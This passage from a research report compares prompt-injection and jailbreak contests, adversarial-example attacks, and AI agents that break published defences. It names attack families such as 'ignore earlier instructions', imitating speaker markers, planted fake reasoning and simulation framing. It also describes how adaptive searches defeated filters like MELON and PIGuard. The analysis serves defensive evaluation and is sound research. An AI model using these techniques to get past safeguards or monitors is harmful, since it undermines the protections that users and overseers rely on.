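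In the other contests, mellowmax, searches started from known triggers, and the 2022 weight classifiers all raised scores, but only mellowmax would be equally available to someone who had just one model and no help from the organisers. It needs only the target model and a chosen output, so it could help anyone with access to the weights. Starting a search from known triggers requires someone to have found triggers already, and the classifiers require hundreds of labelled models.

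## Records of contests in which people write the prompts

A prompt typed by hand gives no sign of where its author got the idea, whereas a program like GCG leaves code that others can inspect. The best substitute for that code is the organisers' full log, which lists every prompt with its time, its target and sometimes its author, while a final ranking has only one score per entrant. Researchers can sort the logged prompts into families that rely on the same idea and count how often entrants used each one. They can also find the first prompt in a family that worked and check whether other entrants then took it up.

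### HackAPrompt and the spread of one trick

HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, had ten challenges. In each, a language model had an ordinary task such as translation, and entrants had to make it output a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for three models. Entrants solved nine of the challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

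The organisers published two sets of prompts. In the playground, where entrants tried out ideas, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts that entrants submitted for a score. Entrants mostly submitted what had already worked, so the submissions leave out nearly all the failures. Each submission contained a prompt for every challenge. An entrant who improved one prompt sent the others in again, so some of the successes may be repeats.

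Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques, some from earlier papers and some from the contest, and had GPT-4 sort 1,000 prompts by technique. Almost every prompt contained one plain instruction or several combined. The next most common technique was telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, according to the paper's text, or writing the prompt as a continuation of the organisers' instructions, according to a figure caption. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 75% of the time, so a small difference between two techniques would mean little.

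ChatGPT often produced the required phrase and then kept writing, which didn't count as a success. One team realised that a very long input would prevent this by leaving the model room for only a short answer. Leaderboard scores then rose sharply. Prompts in the playground also became much longer for a time, probably because of this new technique.

The scoring rule exaggerated the effect of this discovery. A successful prompt earned the challenge's difficulty multiplied by 100,000 minus the prompt's length in tokens, and the organisers doubled the result for ChatGPT. At a difficulty of 1, a 3,000-token prompt scored 194,000 on ChatGPT, while even the shortest prompt scored less than 100,000 on another model. Because the length penalty was so small compared with the ChatGPT bonus, a team that had solved a challenge on another model could almost double its score by solving it again on ChatGPT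 with a long prompt.

The playground log is anonymous, so nobody can count the teams that adopted the trick or tell which of them copied it and which worked it out alone. Schulhoff and colleagues do report that several teams discovered the same two-token solution to another challenge.

### Repeats and rewordings in LLMail-Inject

LLMail-Inject, organised mainly by researchers at Microsoft, simulated an email assistant. Entrants wrote emails for the assistant to read while it worked for its user. An email succeeded if no defence flagged it and the assistant sent a message that the user hadn't asked for, with the required recipient and content. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people took part in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

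The participants made 461,640 submissions but wrote only 208,095 different prompts, so 55% of submissions repeated an earlier text. Most of this repetition probably came from teams reusing their own emails rather than copying each other. The first phase had 40 combinations of task, model and defence, and a team with a working email had good reason to try it on all of them. One of the two models also gave inconsistent answers, so a team could resubmit the same email in the hope of a better result.

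Some prompts counted as distinct also differ less than they seem to. One winning team had a language model repeatedly reword a working email while keeping its structure, and about one in 10 to 15 versions succeeded. Each version counts as a distinct prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped the prompts by vocabulary and found that 45% fitted no group, which they present as evidence of diversity. But this method can't distinguish a new idea from an old one in new words, and it would treat a translated prompt as very different from the original.

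A language model also derived 12 attack families from the successful attacks of the second phase, including false claims of authority, social pressure and forged summaries. The full set of prompts wasn't sorted into these families, so nobody knows how often entrants used each one.

Their coarser labels suggest that entrants moved from open commands towards requests disguised as office mail, although new people had joined and the defences had changed between phases. A language model classified the prompts that had failed to make the assistant send anything. It marked 17% of those from the first phase and 43% of those from the second as "unclear", a label for emails that seemed to address a person rather than the assistant.

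Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded, or about 3,000 of 371,000. Another 21,400 made the assistant send exactly the right message, but a defence flagged them. Because teams could fail as often as they liked at no cost, Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated a team success rate:

team success rate = teams that solved a task / teams that attempted it

In one task, teams had to get the assistant to send out a confidential figure from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of teams got past a text classifier, 32% got past a second language model acting as a judge, and 17% got past all the defences together. Across all tasks, teams that beat the classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and those that beat the judge made 506. A team's success may therefore owe more to persistence than to a good idea.

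For the second phase, the organisers tried to stop entrants from reusing successful attacks from the first. They had a language model paraphrase each sentence of those attacks and measured how close in meaning each paraphrase was to the original. The system was meant to block any new sentence that was as close to a known attack as that attack's paraphrases were. No comparable measure against copying is reported for the other contests in this section.

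In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were in place. The blocklist may not be the reason, because the organisers introduced new detectors, stricter instructions and a filter for special characters at the same time.

Running the original detectors on attacks from both phases gives better evidence. The text classifier caught 60.4% of the first phase's attacks but only 42.5% of the second's, which Abdelnabi and colleagues take as a sign that the attacks had become harder. But the detection rate rose from 76.1% to 89.6% for TaskTracker, which uses a model's internal activity to detect when it has drifted from its task. One explanation is that entrants had found new wording for attacks that still affected the model in much the same way, as one would expect under a rule that blocks paraphrases. Results from two detectors aren't enough to confirm this.

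### One template, many successes

The 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge, run by the security company Gray Swan AI, shows how much one reusable attack can add to an entrant's total. Entrants hid instructions in emails, code or web pages that an AI agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, count 464 entrants and 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The scenarios have since been used to test the automated attacker that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*.

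Entrants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures exclude repeats of the same text by the same entrant on the same model in the same scenario. An attack with one comma changed counts as new, as does an identical attack on a second model.

To find near-copies, Dziemian and colleagues converted successful attacks into vectors that represent their meaning and linked any two with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. They then looked for linked groups that covered at least three scenarios and found five templates.

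| Template, in general terms | Successful attacks | Scenarios | Models | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Poses as a formal document with new rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Uses formatting to make rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invents a mode that changes how rules apply | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Opens with harmless content | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

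Four entrants produced 98 successful attacks from four templates. If organisers count successful attacks, the first entrant scores 63, although that person had one main idea and changed a few words at a time. Someone who found ten unrelated attacks and used each once would score 10. If the organisers counted templates instead, the scores would be 1 and 10, which undervalues the first entrant, since a text that works on nine models is a bigger discovery than one that works on a single model. A fairer record would give the number of distinct templates and how widely each one worked.

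An attack's success on other models also depended on which model it had originally beaten. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of between 44% and 81% on each of the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An entrant who broke the hardest model first could then succeed against others with little extra thought. Entrants could also refine an attack on one model and adapt it for others during the contest, which may have made attacks seem more transferable than they naturally are.

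The five templates cover 117 attacks, about 4% of the sample of 2,679 from which they were apparently drawn. Templates could account for a much higher share of all 8,648 successful attacks, because the sample included at most nine successes for each pairing of model and scenario and so left out many repeats.

The log also gives only weak evidence that attacks spread between people. For most models, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so entrants as a group didn't become noticeably more successful over time. The rise steepened for a few models, and for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 it did so when a widely usable template was discovered. Since one person was behind each of the first four templates, the steeper stretches may reflect an entrant reusing their own work.

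Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to sort the attempts into 27 families, with an average of four families per attempt. The most successful family, which plants fake reasoning for the model to adopt as its own, worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The next two most successful families were old persuasion techniques. One tells the model to suspend its doubts, and the other offers it rewards or threatens it. Knowing an attack's family is therefore little help in predicting whether it will work. Even these small differences are uncertain, because an entrant who sends hundreds of similar prompts can shift a family's rate, and the analysis doesn't correct for this.

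### The last challenge in the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest

In September 2025, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, and Hack The Box, a security training platform, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. Of the active players, 213 (98%) solved the first challenge and 74 (34%) solved the last.

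The 98% is high partly because the study defines an active player as someone who solved at least one challenge, which excludes anyone who tried the first challenge, failed and gave up. The 34% is low partly because 47 active players never opened the last challenge. Of the 170 who did, 44% solved it.

The published counts also imply that 123 players solved all ten of the other challenges. All of them tried the last one, and 72 (59%) succeeded.

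Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that simple tricks are widespread and that few people can carry out attacks with several steps. That may be right, but the study can't show whether the last challenge defeated the known tricks or just required more of them in a row. If it had three separate steps and each stopped 16% of the players who reached it, the share of active players that three of the easier challenges stopped, then 0.84³, or 59%, would get through without needing a new idea. The result would be the same if one step resisted every known trick and 59% of these players found a way past it.

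To separate the two explanations, the organisers would need results for each step, or a one-step version of the challenge with the same safeguards. The study includes neither. The last challenge also had its own scenario and was the only one rated medium instead of easy. Some players solved it without a feature that the organisers had expected them to use, so the number of steps varied between players.

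According to the study, disguising a request in an unusual format reliably got past filters, and the study's data show how quickly strategies spread. It gives no counts for either claim. Its figures cover which challenges players opened and solved, and when. Half of the players solved their first challenge within about 19 minutes of opening one. They may have arrived with tricks that worked, or the first challenge may have been easy enough to solve without any.

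Players solved about 84% of the challenges they opened. This appears far higher than the success rates in the other contests, but the difference depends heavily on what the organisers counted as one try.

| Contest | One try | Number of tries | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, playground | A test prompt | 560,161 | 7.7% |
| HackAPrompt, submissions | A prompt entered for a score | 41,596 | 83.2% |
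| LLMail-Inject, first phase | An email | 370,724 | under 1% |
| 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge | An exchange with an agent | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box | Opening a challenge | 2,116 | 84% |

A player could send many prompts after opening a challenge once. The success rate in the 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge also depends on which attempts are counted. It is 3.2% across all attempts, but 12.8% across the 67,634 for which entrants requested an official judgement.

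### What entrants had read

None of the four records shows what entrants had read or practised before they began. The closest is the LLMail-Inject paper, which includes accounts from five leading teams. One team, which joined late and had only six days, said it started from attacks described in the literature. Another said most of its ideas came from trying everything until something worked.

All three first-phase teams in that group imitated the markers that separate one speaker from another in a model's input. They could have learned to do this from a paper, the model's public documentation, another team or their own experiments. The organisers had also directed every entrant to public descriptions of the defences, but the paper doesn't record who used those descriptions.

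HackAPrompt's entrants could learn known techniques from Learn Prompting, an online guide by the contest's lead organiser. The organisers held office hours on the guide's chat server, and the paper credits the guide as a source for some of its 29 techniques. Many working jailbreaks were also available online. A prompt that uses one of these techniques therefore doesn't show whether the entrant read about it or worked it out alone.

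Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that entrants may have written similar attacks because they knew the same techniques. This explanation applies most clearly to the template that nine people used. Outsiders can't investigate much further because only government institutes received the full data, while each AI company received part of it. The public release contains 95 successful attacks, all on one model.

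The LLMail-Inject data are public and include team numbers and times, so a researcher could trace which team first used a particular wording and which teams used it later. Comparing the prompts with collections published before December 2024 would also reveal text that entrants had copied from public sources, but not ideas they had read about and put into their own words.

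## Controlled comparisons of known attacks with new ones

A contest log records what entrants submitted, but not how well an unmodified public attack would have done. To find out, someone has to run the public attack and the new one on the same models, ideally with the same amount of computing. Researchers have done this most often with image classifiers. A 2021 contest is a good starting point because every entrant had the same targets and small budget.

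### The 2021 white-box contest

Tsinghua University and Alibaba organised the contest for a workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 1,600 teams made over 2,500 submissions. Each submission was a program that attacked 15 models, 13 for small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and two for larger ones from ImageNet. The organisers used only adversarially trained models, because they were the best known defences and their gradients were usable.

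An attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on CIFAR-10 images and 4 on ImageNet images, and had to average fewer than 100 gradient calculations per image. The score was the average percentage of images that the models misclassified. For the second stage, the organisers switched to 15 secret models so that teams could not tune their programs to particular targets. Twenty teams reached the final, which used the secret models and ten times as many images.

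The top six teams finished between 50.887 and 51.104, a spread of 0.217 points, or about 22 images in every 10,000. S3L, the third-placed team, found in its tests that about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so teams were competing over the remaining 10%.

The usual starting point was projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated attack run from a randomly altered copy of the image, often with several restarts. Four of the top six teams also used output diversified initialisation (ODI), a 2020 technique for choosing better starting points. Before the attack proper begins, ODI takes a few steps of this form:

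x ← x + η·sign(∇(w·f(x)))

Here f(x) gives the model's logits, w contains one random number between −1 and 1 for each class, and η is the step size. Each restart uses a new w, which pushes the model's output in a new direction.

The fourth-placed team, BorderLine, recorded its first-stage score after each change. The last column treats plain PGD as the trivial entry.

| Attack | Score | Share of the winner's gain over PGD |
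|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 | 0% |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76 | 88% |
| The same, with a new target class at each restart | 52.09 | 93% |
| The same, with momentum | 52.23 | 95% |
| The same, with BorderLine's own starting points instead of ODI | 52.40 | 98% |
| Winner (green hand) | 52.53 | 100% |

The first four attacks use only published techniques, so public material accounts for 95% of the winner's gain over PGD. The share would be higher if the baseline were unaltered images instead of PGD, because PGD is a strong attack.

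Having the techniques was not enough to do well, though. In *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, an entrant called c0ldstudy describes combining ODI's sampling method with the main component of another public attack, scoring 47.11 and finishing 38th of 1,681 teams. Only 20 teams reached the final, so this was probably a second-stage score. The winner scored 50.93 in the second stage. c0ldstudy therefore scored almost four points less than the winner with much the same published parts, a far larger difference than the 0.17 points BorderLine gained from its own idea. c0ldstudy assumed that most of the top entries differed mainly in their parameters and "some tricks".

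### AutoAttack

The public component that c0ldstudy borrowed comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run on a new defence without tuning. Croce and Hein built it because researchers kept overestimating their own defences (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). An attack can fail because its step size was badly chosen, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

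Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with a step size of twice the permitted change. At set checkpoints, if progress has slowed (for example, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss), they halve the step size and continue from the best image found so far.

The two versions use different losses because the usual one, cross-entropy, can hide the gradient. Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The model assigns that class a probability of about 0.67, and the gradient is informative. If the developer multiplies all the logits by 100, the model makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient becomes zero and the attack has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative uses a ratio of logits:

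DLR = −(z_y − max z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. In the example, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

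Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed program, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed defences. In all but two cases it measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 points. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Adaptive Auto Attack

The contest's winning team later published its method as Adaptive Auto Attack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team placed first among 1,681 and compares the method with AutoAttack on nearly 50 defences. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 defences under each attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

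| Defence | No attack | Reported by its authors | PGD | PGD with ODI | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT (largest model, extra data) | 91.10 | 65.87 | 66.75 | 66.06 | 65.88 | 65.78 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 54.02 | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 |
| Interpolation | 90.25 | 68.70 | 66.72 | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 |
| Regularization | 90.84 | 77.68 | 52.77 | 19.73 | 1.35 | 0.89 |

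On ULAT, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 25.22 points and the new method by 25.32, so AutoAttack achieved 99.6% of the new method's reduction. Across all the defences, accuracy was on average about 0.1 points lower under the new method than under AutoAttack.

The larger difference is in the amount of computation. On ULAT, AutoAttack needed 51.2 million forward passes, which produce the model's output, and 12.9 million backward passes, which calculate gradients. Adaptive Auto Attack needed 4.49 million forward passes and 2.20 million backward passes, or 11.4 and 5.9 times fewer. On average across all the defences, it needed 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes.

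Much of the saving in forward passes probably comes from leaving out Square Attack. If Square Attack uses all 5,000 of its queries on each of the roughly 6,590 test images where AutoAttack never fools the model, it accounts for about 33 million of AutoAttack's 51.2 million forward passes. Without those passes, the advantage would shrink from 11.4 times to about four times. Leaving out Square Attack can't explain the advantage in backward passes, since Square Attack doesn't use any.

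The rest of the saving comes from two changes. The first is to give up on difficult images. At each restart the program sorts the remaining images by loss and drops those furthest from being misclassified. It starts by dropping none, then drops a further 10% each time until only a few are left. The contest's limit on gradients encouraged this engineering refinement. S3L instead tried a larger change than the rules allowed and dropped any image that was still classified correctly.

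The second change is more plausibly a new method. ODI draws the numbers in w at random, but Liu and colleagues found that the draws that led to successful attacks were biased in a way that depended on the model. Their program therefore draws at random for the first restart, adds up the successful draws for each class, and favours the sign of each sum in later draws. If three successful draws gave the correct class −0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, the sum is −0.7, so later draws for that class come from the range −0.5 to 0.1.

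The biased draws added little beyond ODI. On a defence called Feature Scatter, with 500 iterations per image, plain PGD reduced accuracy to 52.98%, PGD with ODI to 38.56%, and PGD with the biased draws to 38.08%. ODI, which was already published, had therefore achieved 97% of the improvement over plain PGD. By the grades used in this report, Adaptive Auto Attack is mostly engineering refinement with one modest new component. Its tenfold saving is still valuable to anyone testing many models, and it can decide who wins a contest with a fixed budget.

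The published version also differs from the contest entry. It made about 220 gradient calculations per image on ULAT, more than twice what the contest allowed. PGD and ODI each ran for 100 iterations in the same comparison, so the published version's narrow lead over ODI on that model may be partly due to its extra calculations.

### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and distributes the defended models. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy anyone has reported to the site, so readers can compare a known attack with newer ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) took all 92 of its defended models from RobustBench.

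In early April 2026, its list for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, had 38 models. The two figures were identical for 34 of them. A 2024 attack called MALT had lowered the top model's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

The list slightly understates what newer attacks can do. It gives 36.88% in both columns for one ULAT model, although Liu and colleagues measured 36.86% with Adaptive Auto Attack. Matching figures can mean that nobody submitted the better result, but differences this small would hardly change anyone's view of a defence.

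The largest gap belongs to MeanSparse, an extra component that its developers add to a model after training. RobustBench has results for the same models with and without it:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

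Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to make both models about two points more robust, but under the best known attack, both are slightly less robust with it than without it. The stronger attack combined AutoAttack's versions of PGD with BPDA, a technique that replaces a component that has unhelpful gradients with a smooth approximation when calculating the attacker's gradient. BPDA was already published, but someone had to recognize that it was needed to test MeanSparse.

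RobustBench also chooses its defences in a way that favours AutoAttack. It excludes defences that use randomness or run their own optimisation, on the grounds that these often only make gradient attacks harder. The rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but it removes many of the targets on which a fixed attack would be most likely to fail. The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks, to keep new defences from overadapting to AutoAttack.

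### Thirteen defences that needed their own attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen less standard published defences and broke all of them. All thirteen had code available, and most of their inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Reusing an earlier adaptive attack was often not enough, and no single strategy would have worked on every defence.

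One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output can change abruptly. The exact gradient at one point then gives very little information about the output a short distance away, so an ordinary gradient attack fails to find a useful direction.

Suppose the loss is x rounded down to one decimal place, so that its graph is a staircase. At x = 0.32 the loss is 0.3 and the gradient is zero, so an attacker who looks only at that point would conclude that changing x has no effect. The attacker can find the overall slope by comparing points farther apart. The loss is 0 at x = 0.07 and 0.5 at x = 0.57, so it rises by 0.5 over a distance of 0.5, which is a slope of 1.

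The attack on k-winners-take-all used the same principle in many dimensions:

1. It made many small random changes to the image and measured the loss for each.
2. It combined these measurements into an estimate of the direction in which the loss rises overall.
3. It moved the image in that direction, as PGD would, and repeated the process.

Estimating gradients from queries was already a standard black-box technique. The new contribution was working out why the usual attack failed and recognising that a method designed for attackers without the weights would also help one who had them. As with MeanSparse, all the components were public, but an entrant who ran only the default tools would have reported that the defence was strong.

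### Static and adaptive attacks on language-model defences

The gaps have been much larger for language-model defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three of the defences change or repeat the instructions given to the model, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate filter to detect attacks, and two rely on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

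Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work. One was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote candidate texts, using the target's responses and a score from a second model. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives success rates in percent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents, for this search and for a static attack that used a single published template unchanged.

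| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The GPT-5 Mini results show that a static test can mislead. The template never worked on that model, even without a defence, so testing with it could not distinguish a useful defence from a useless one. Across all four models, the template's success rate ranged from 0% to 40% of the search attack's. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but using it cut the agent's success at ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

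The template had one try and the search had hundreds, so these gaps reflect both adaptation and persistence and don't measure the value of a new idea. Separating the two would require trying several hundred different published prompts on each scenario without adapting to the responses, and Nasr and colleagues report no such test. Persistence may not be the main factor with Gemini, though, because the median successful search needed only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

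The search also seems to have produced very little that was new. Nasr and colleagues looked through its attacks and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature and the internet. They describe their approach as applying existing ideas adaptively and carefully. On this evidence, an attacker can raise the success rate against a defence from 0% to 89% by recombining and adjusting known techniques.

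Results for MELON give a rough idea of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. Against a Llama 3.3 model protected by MELON, the static template succeeded 23% of the time. The search reached 76% without being told about the defence, because it happened to find texts that worked in only one of the two runs. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it reached 95%, a gain of 19 points. Most of the improvement over the template came from reacting to the target's responses.

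Another automated attack used a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks and given the methods section of each defence's paper. It succeeded 98% of the time against a defence called RPO and every time against another, Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues also ran GCG, the search program from 2023, against RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Given enough computing, the older public tool did almost as well against RPO as the newer method.

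### Human contestants and the automated search

The study included a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of system, with prizes that favoured short prompts. The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. Each had at least one successful human attacker, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

That comparison is between a crowd of people and a single run of the search, which had one attempt at each scenario and no restarts. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it a lot. The search looks much stronger when compared with individuals. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

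The contestants and the automated search also had different information and goals. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence, whereas the search received a filter's confidence score after each attempt. During the contest, an attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's original task. The automated attacks only had to cause the harmful action, and Nasr and colleagues rescored the human attacks by the same standard for their main results.

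A collective success rate of 100% is also possible when very few attacks succeed. In the contest's results for individual challenges, the success rate per submission rounds to 0.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON and for two versions of GPT-5 with Protect AI. Fewer than one submission in 2,000 therefore worked in each of these challenges, although the study says that somebody succeeded in all of them.

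Contestants succeeded more often against several of the defences than against no defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 28.8% of submissions worked on the undefended version of one scenario and 43.7% on the version with Spotlighting. A likely reason is that contestants found a text that worked on one version and then submitted it to the other, although the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Of the five defences in these results, only MELON clearly lowered the success rate for most models.

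### Standard and unusual defences

The comparisons suggest that new attacks can improve only slightly on public tools against standard defences, but much more against unusual ones. On ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, attacks developed in the six years since AutoAttack have mostly gained a tenth of a point or less. One added component was enough to produce a gap of two points, and a fixed attack could miss the weakness almost entirely in the thirteen defences of 2020 and several of those tested in 2025. Contest organisers who want new attack methods would therefore do better to supply unfamiliar defences than more adversarially trained models.

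The contrast in numbers is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because "known attack" means different things in the two fields. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that runs a new search on every model, whereas the AgentDojo template is a fixed text. The 2025 search is a closer equivalent of AutoAttack. It used much the same procedure throughout and succeeded against most combinations of model and defence. Now that Nasr and colleagues have described it, an entrant could start from it, so new attacks may have much less room to improve on known ones against those defences than the static results suggest.

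Something similar has already happened with images. On the Interpolation defence, the older PGD attack achieved only 44% of the reduction in accuracy that Adaptive Auto Attack did, while the newer AutoAttack achieved 99.6%. How much an attacker can improve on known attacks therefore depends on which attacks are available at the time, as well as on the defence.

A fair test would begin with a group of new defences, half standard and half built on unfamiliar mechanisms, chosen before anyone had attacked them. One team would run the best public search tools unchanged with a generous budget, and experts would then have a fixed time to design their own attacks. If the unchanged tools came within a point or two of the experts on the unfamiliar defences, the distinction between the two kinds of defence would be wrong. It would also be wrong if a new attack lowered the robust accuracy of the leading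 adversarially trained models on RobustBench by five or ten points, since the small gaps there would then reflect a weakness that the attacks tried so far had all missed.

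## AI agents given the papers and code

Contest entrants read papers, choose a method and repair code that doesn't run. A fixed attack tool can't do any of this, but AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, now do some of it. If an agent given only the published papers and code matches a winning attack, the winner probably needed little beyond what was already public.

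There are two objections to this reasoning. An agent may invent something itself, in which case its success is weak evidence about the published material. Its training data may also contain the answer, for example in a paper on breaking the same defence that was published after the contest opened. An agent's failure is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have the right attack but be unable to get the code to run.

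### Research defences and teaching exercises

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. An agent can receive the defence's paper and code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them. The agent counts as breaking a defence if its altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

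Of the 75 implementations, 51 are research code. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) searched 612,495 papers for them and discarded most of the suitable ones because they couldn't get the code to run after a few hours' work. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose writers made the code as simple as possible. The final version of the paper adds results for newer agents.

| Attacker | Teaching defences broken | Research defences broken |
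|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the state of the code. The weakness in a research defence may lie among a thousand unrelated lines. Agents broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. The study did not compare tidy and messy versions of the same defence, so some of the gap may come from the defences themselves.

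The researchers gave the agent a four-step plan modelled on how a human expert would proceed: run the defended model on an image, make it possible to calculate gradients, try the fast gradient sign method, and then iterate it. Sonnet 3.7 completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In half of its 40 failures, it never got the model to run in the required form. General-purpose coding agents without the plan broke none of the defences.

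The attacks in this plan had been public for years, so most of the agent's failures were engineering failures. A few were closer to a lack of ideas. The agent never found a fix when a defence's gradients pointed in an unhelpful direction, as they do with k-winners-take-all.

In early tests, giving agents the defence's paper didn't help and sometimes lowered their success, because they got stuck before the description became useful. Giving them a paper describing a successful attack on the defence made no significant difference either. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that leaked answers in the training data weren't inflating the scores. It also suggests that these agents had enough published ideas but lacked the skill to use them.

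That may no longer be true. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's public collection of agent logs, covers models only up to Sonnet 3.7, and no results for 2026 models appear to have been published. Between Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4, the score on research defences more than doubled, while the score on teaching defences barely changed. Newer models would probably do considerably better on research code.

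### Agents that search for attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published attacks on language models, including GCG and ARCA. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new search program, ran it with a fixed amount of compute and used the score to plan the next version. Like GCG, these programs searched for attack text, so the agent didn't write any itself.

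One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that filters harmful messages. The agent developed its programs on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published attack got 48% of these past the filter, while the best programs from two runs of the agent got 75% and 80% through. Assuming the filter blocks all unaltered requests, the published attack was 59% as effective as the better of the two programs.

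This comparison probably favours the agent. The published attacks apparently had no extra tuning, and the researchers chose each run's best program by its success on the same 40 requests.

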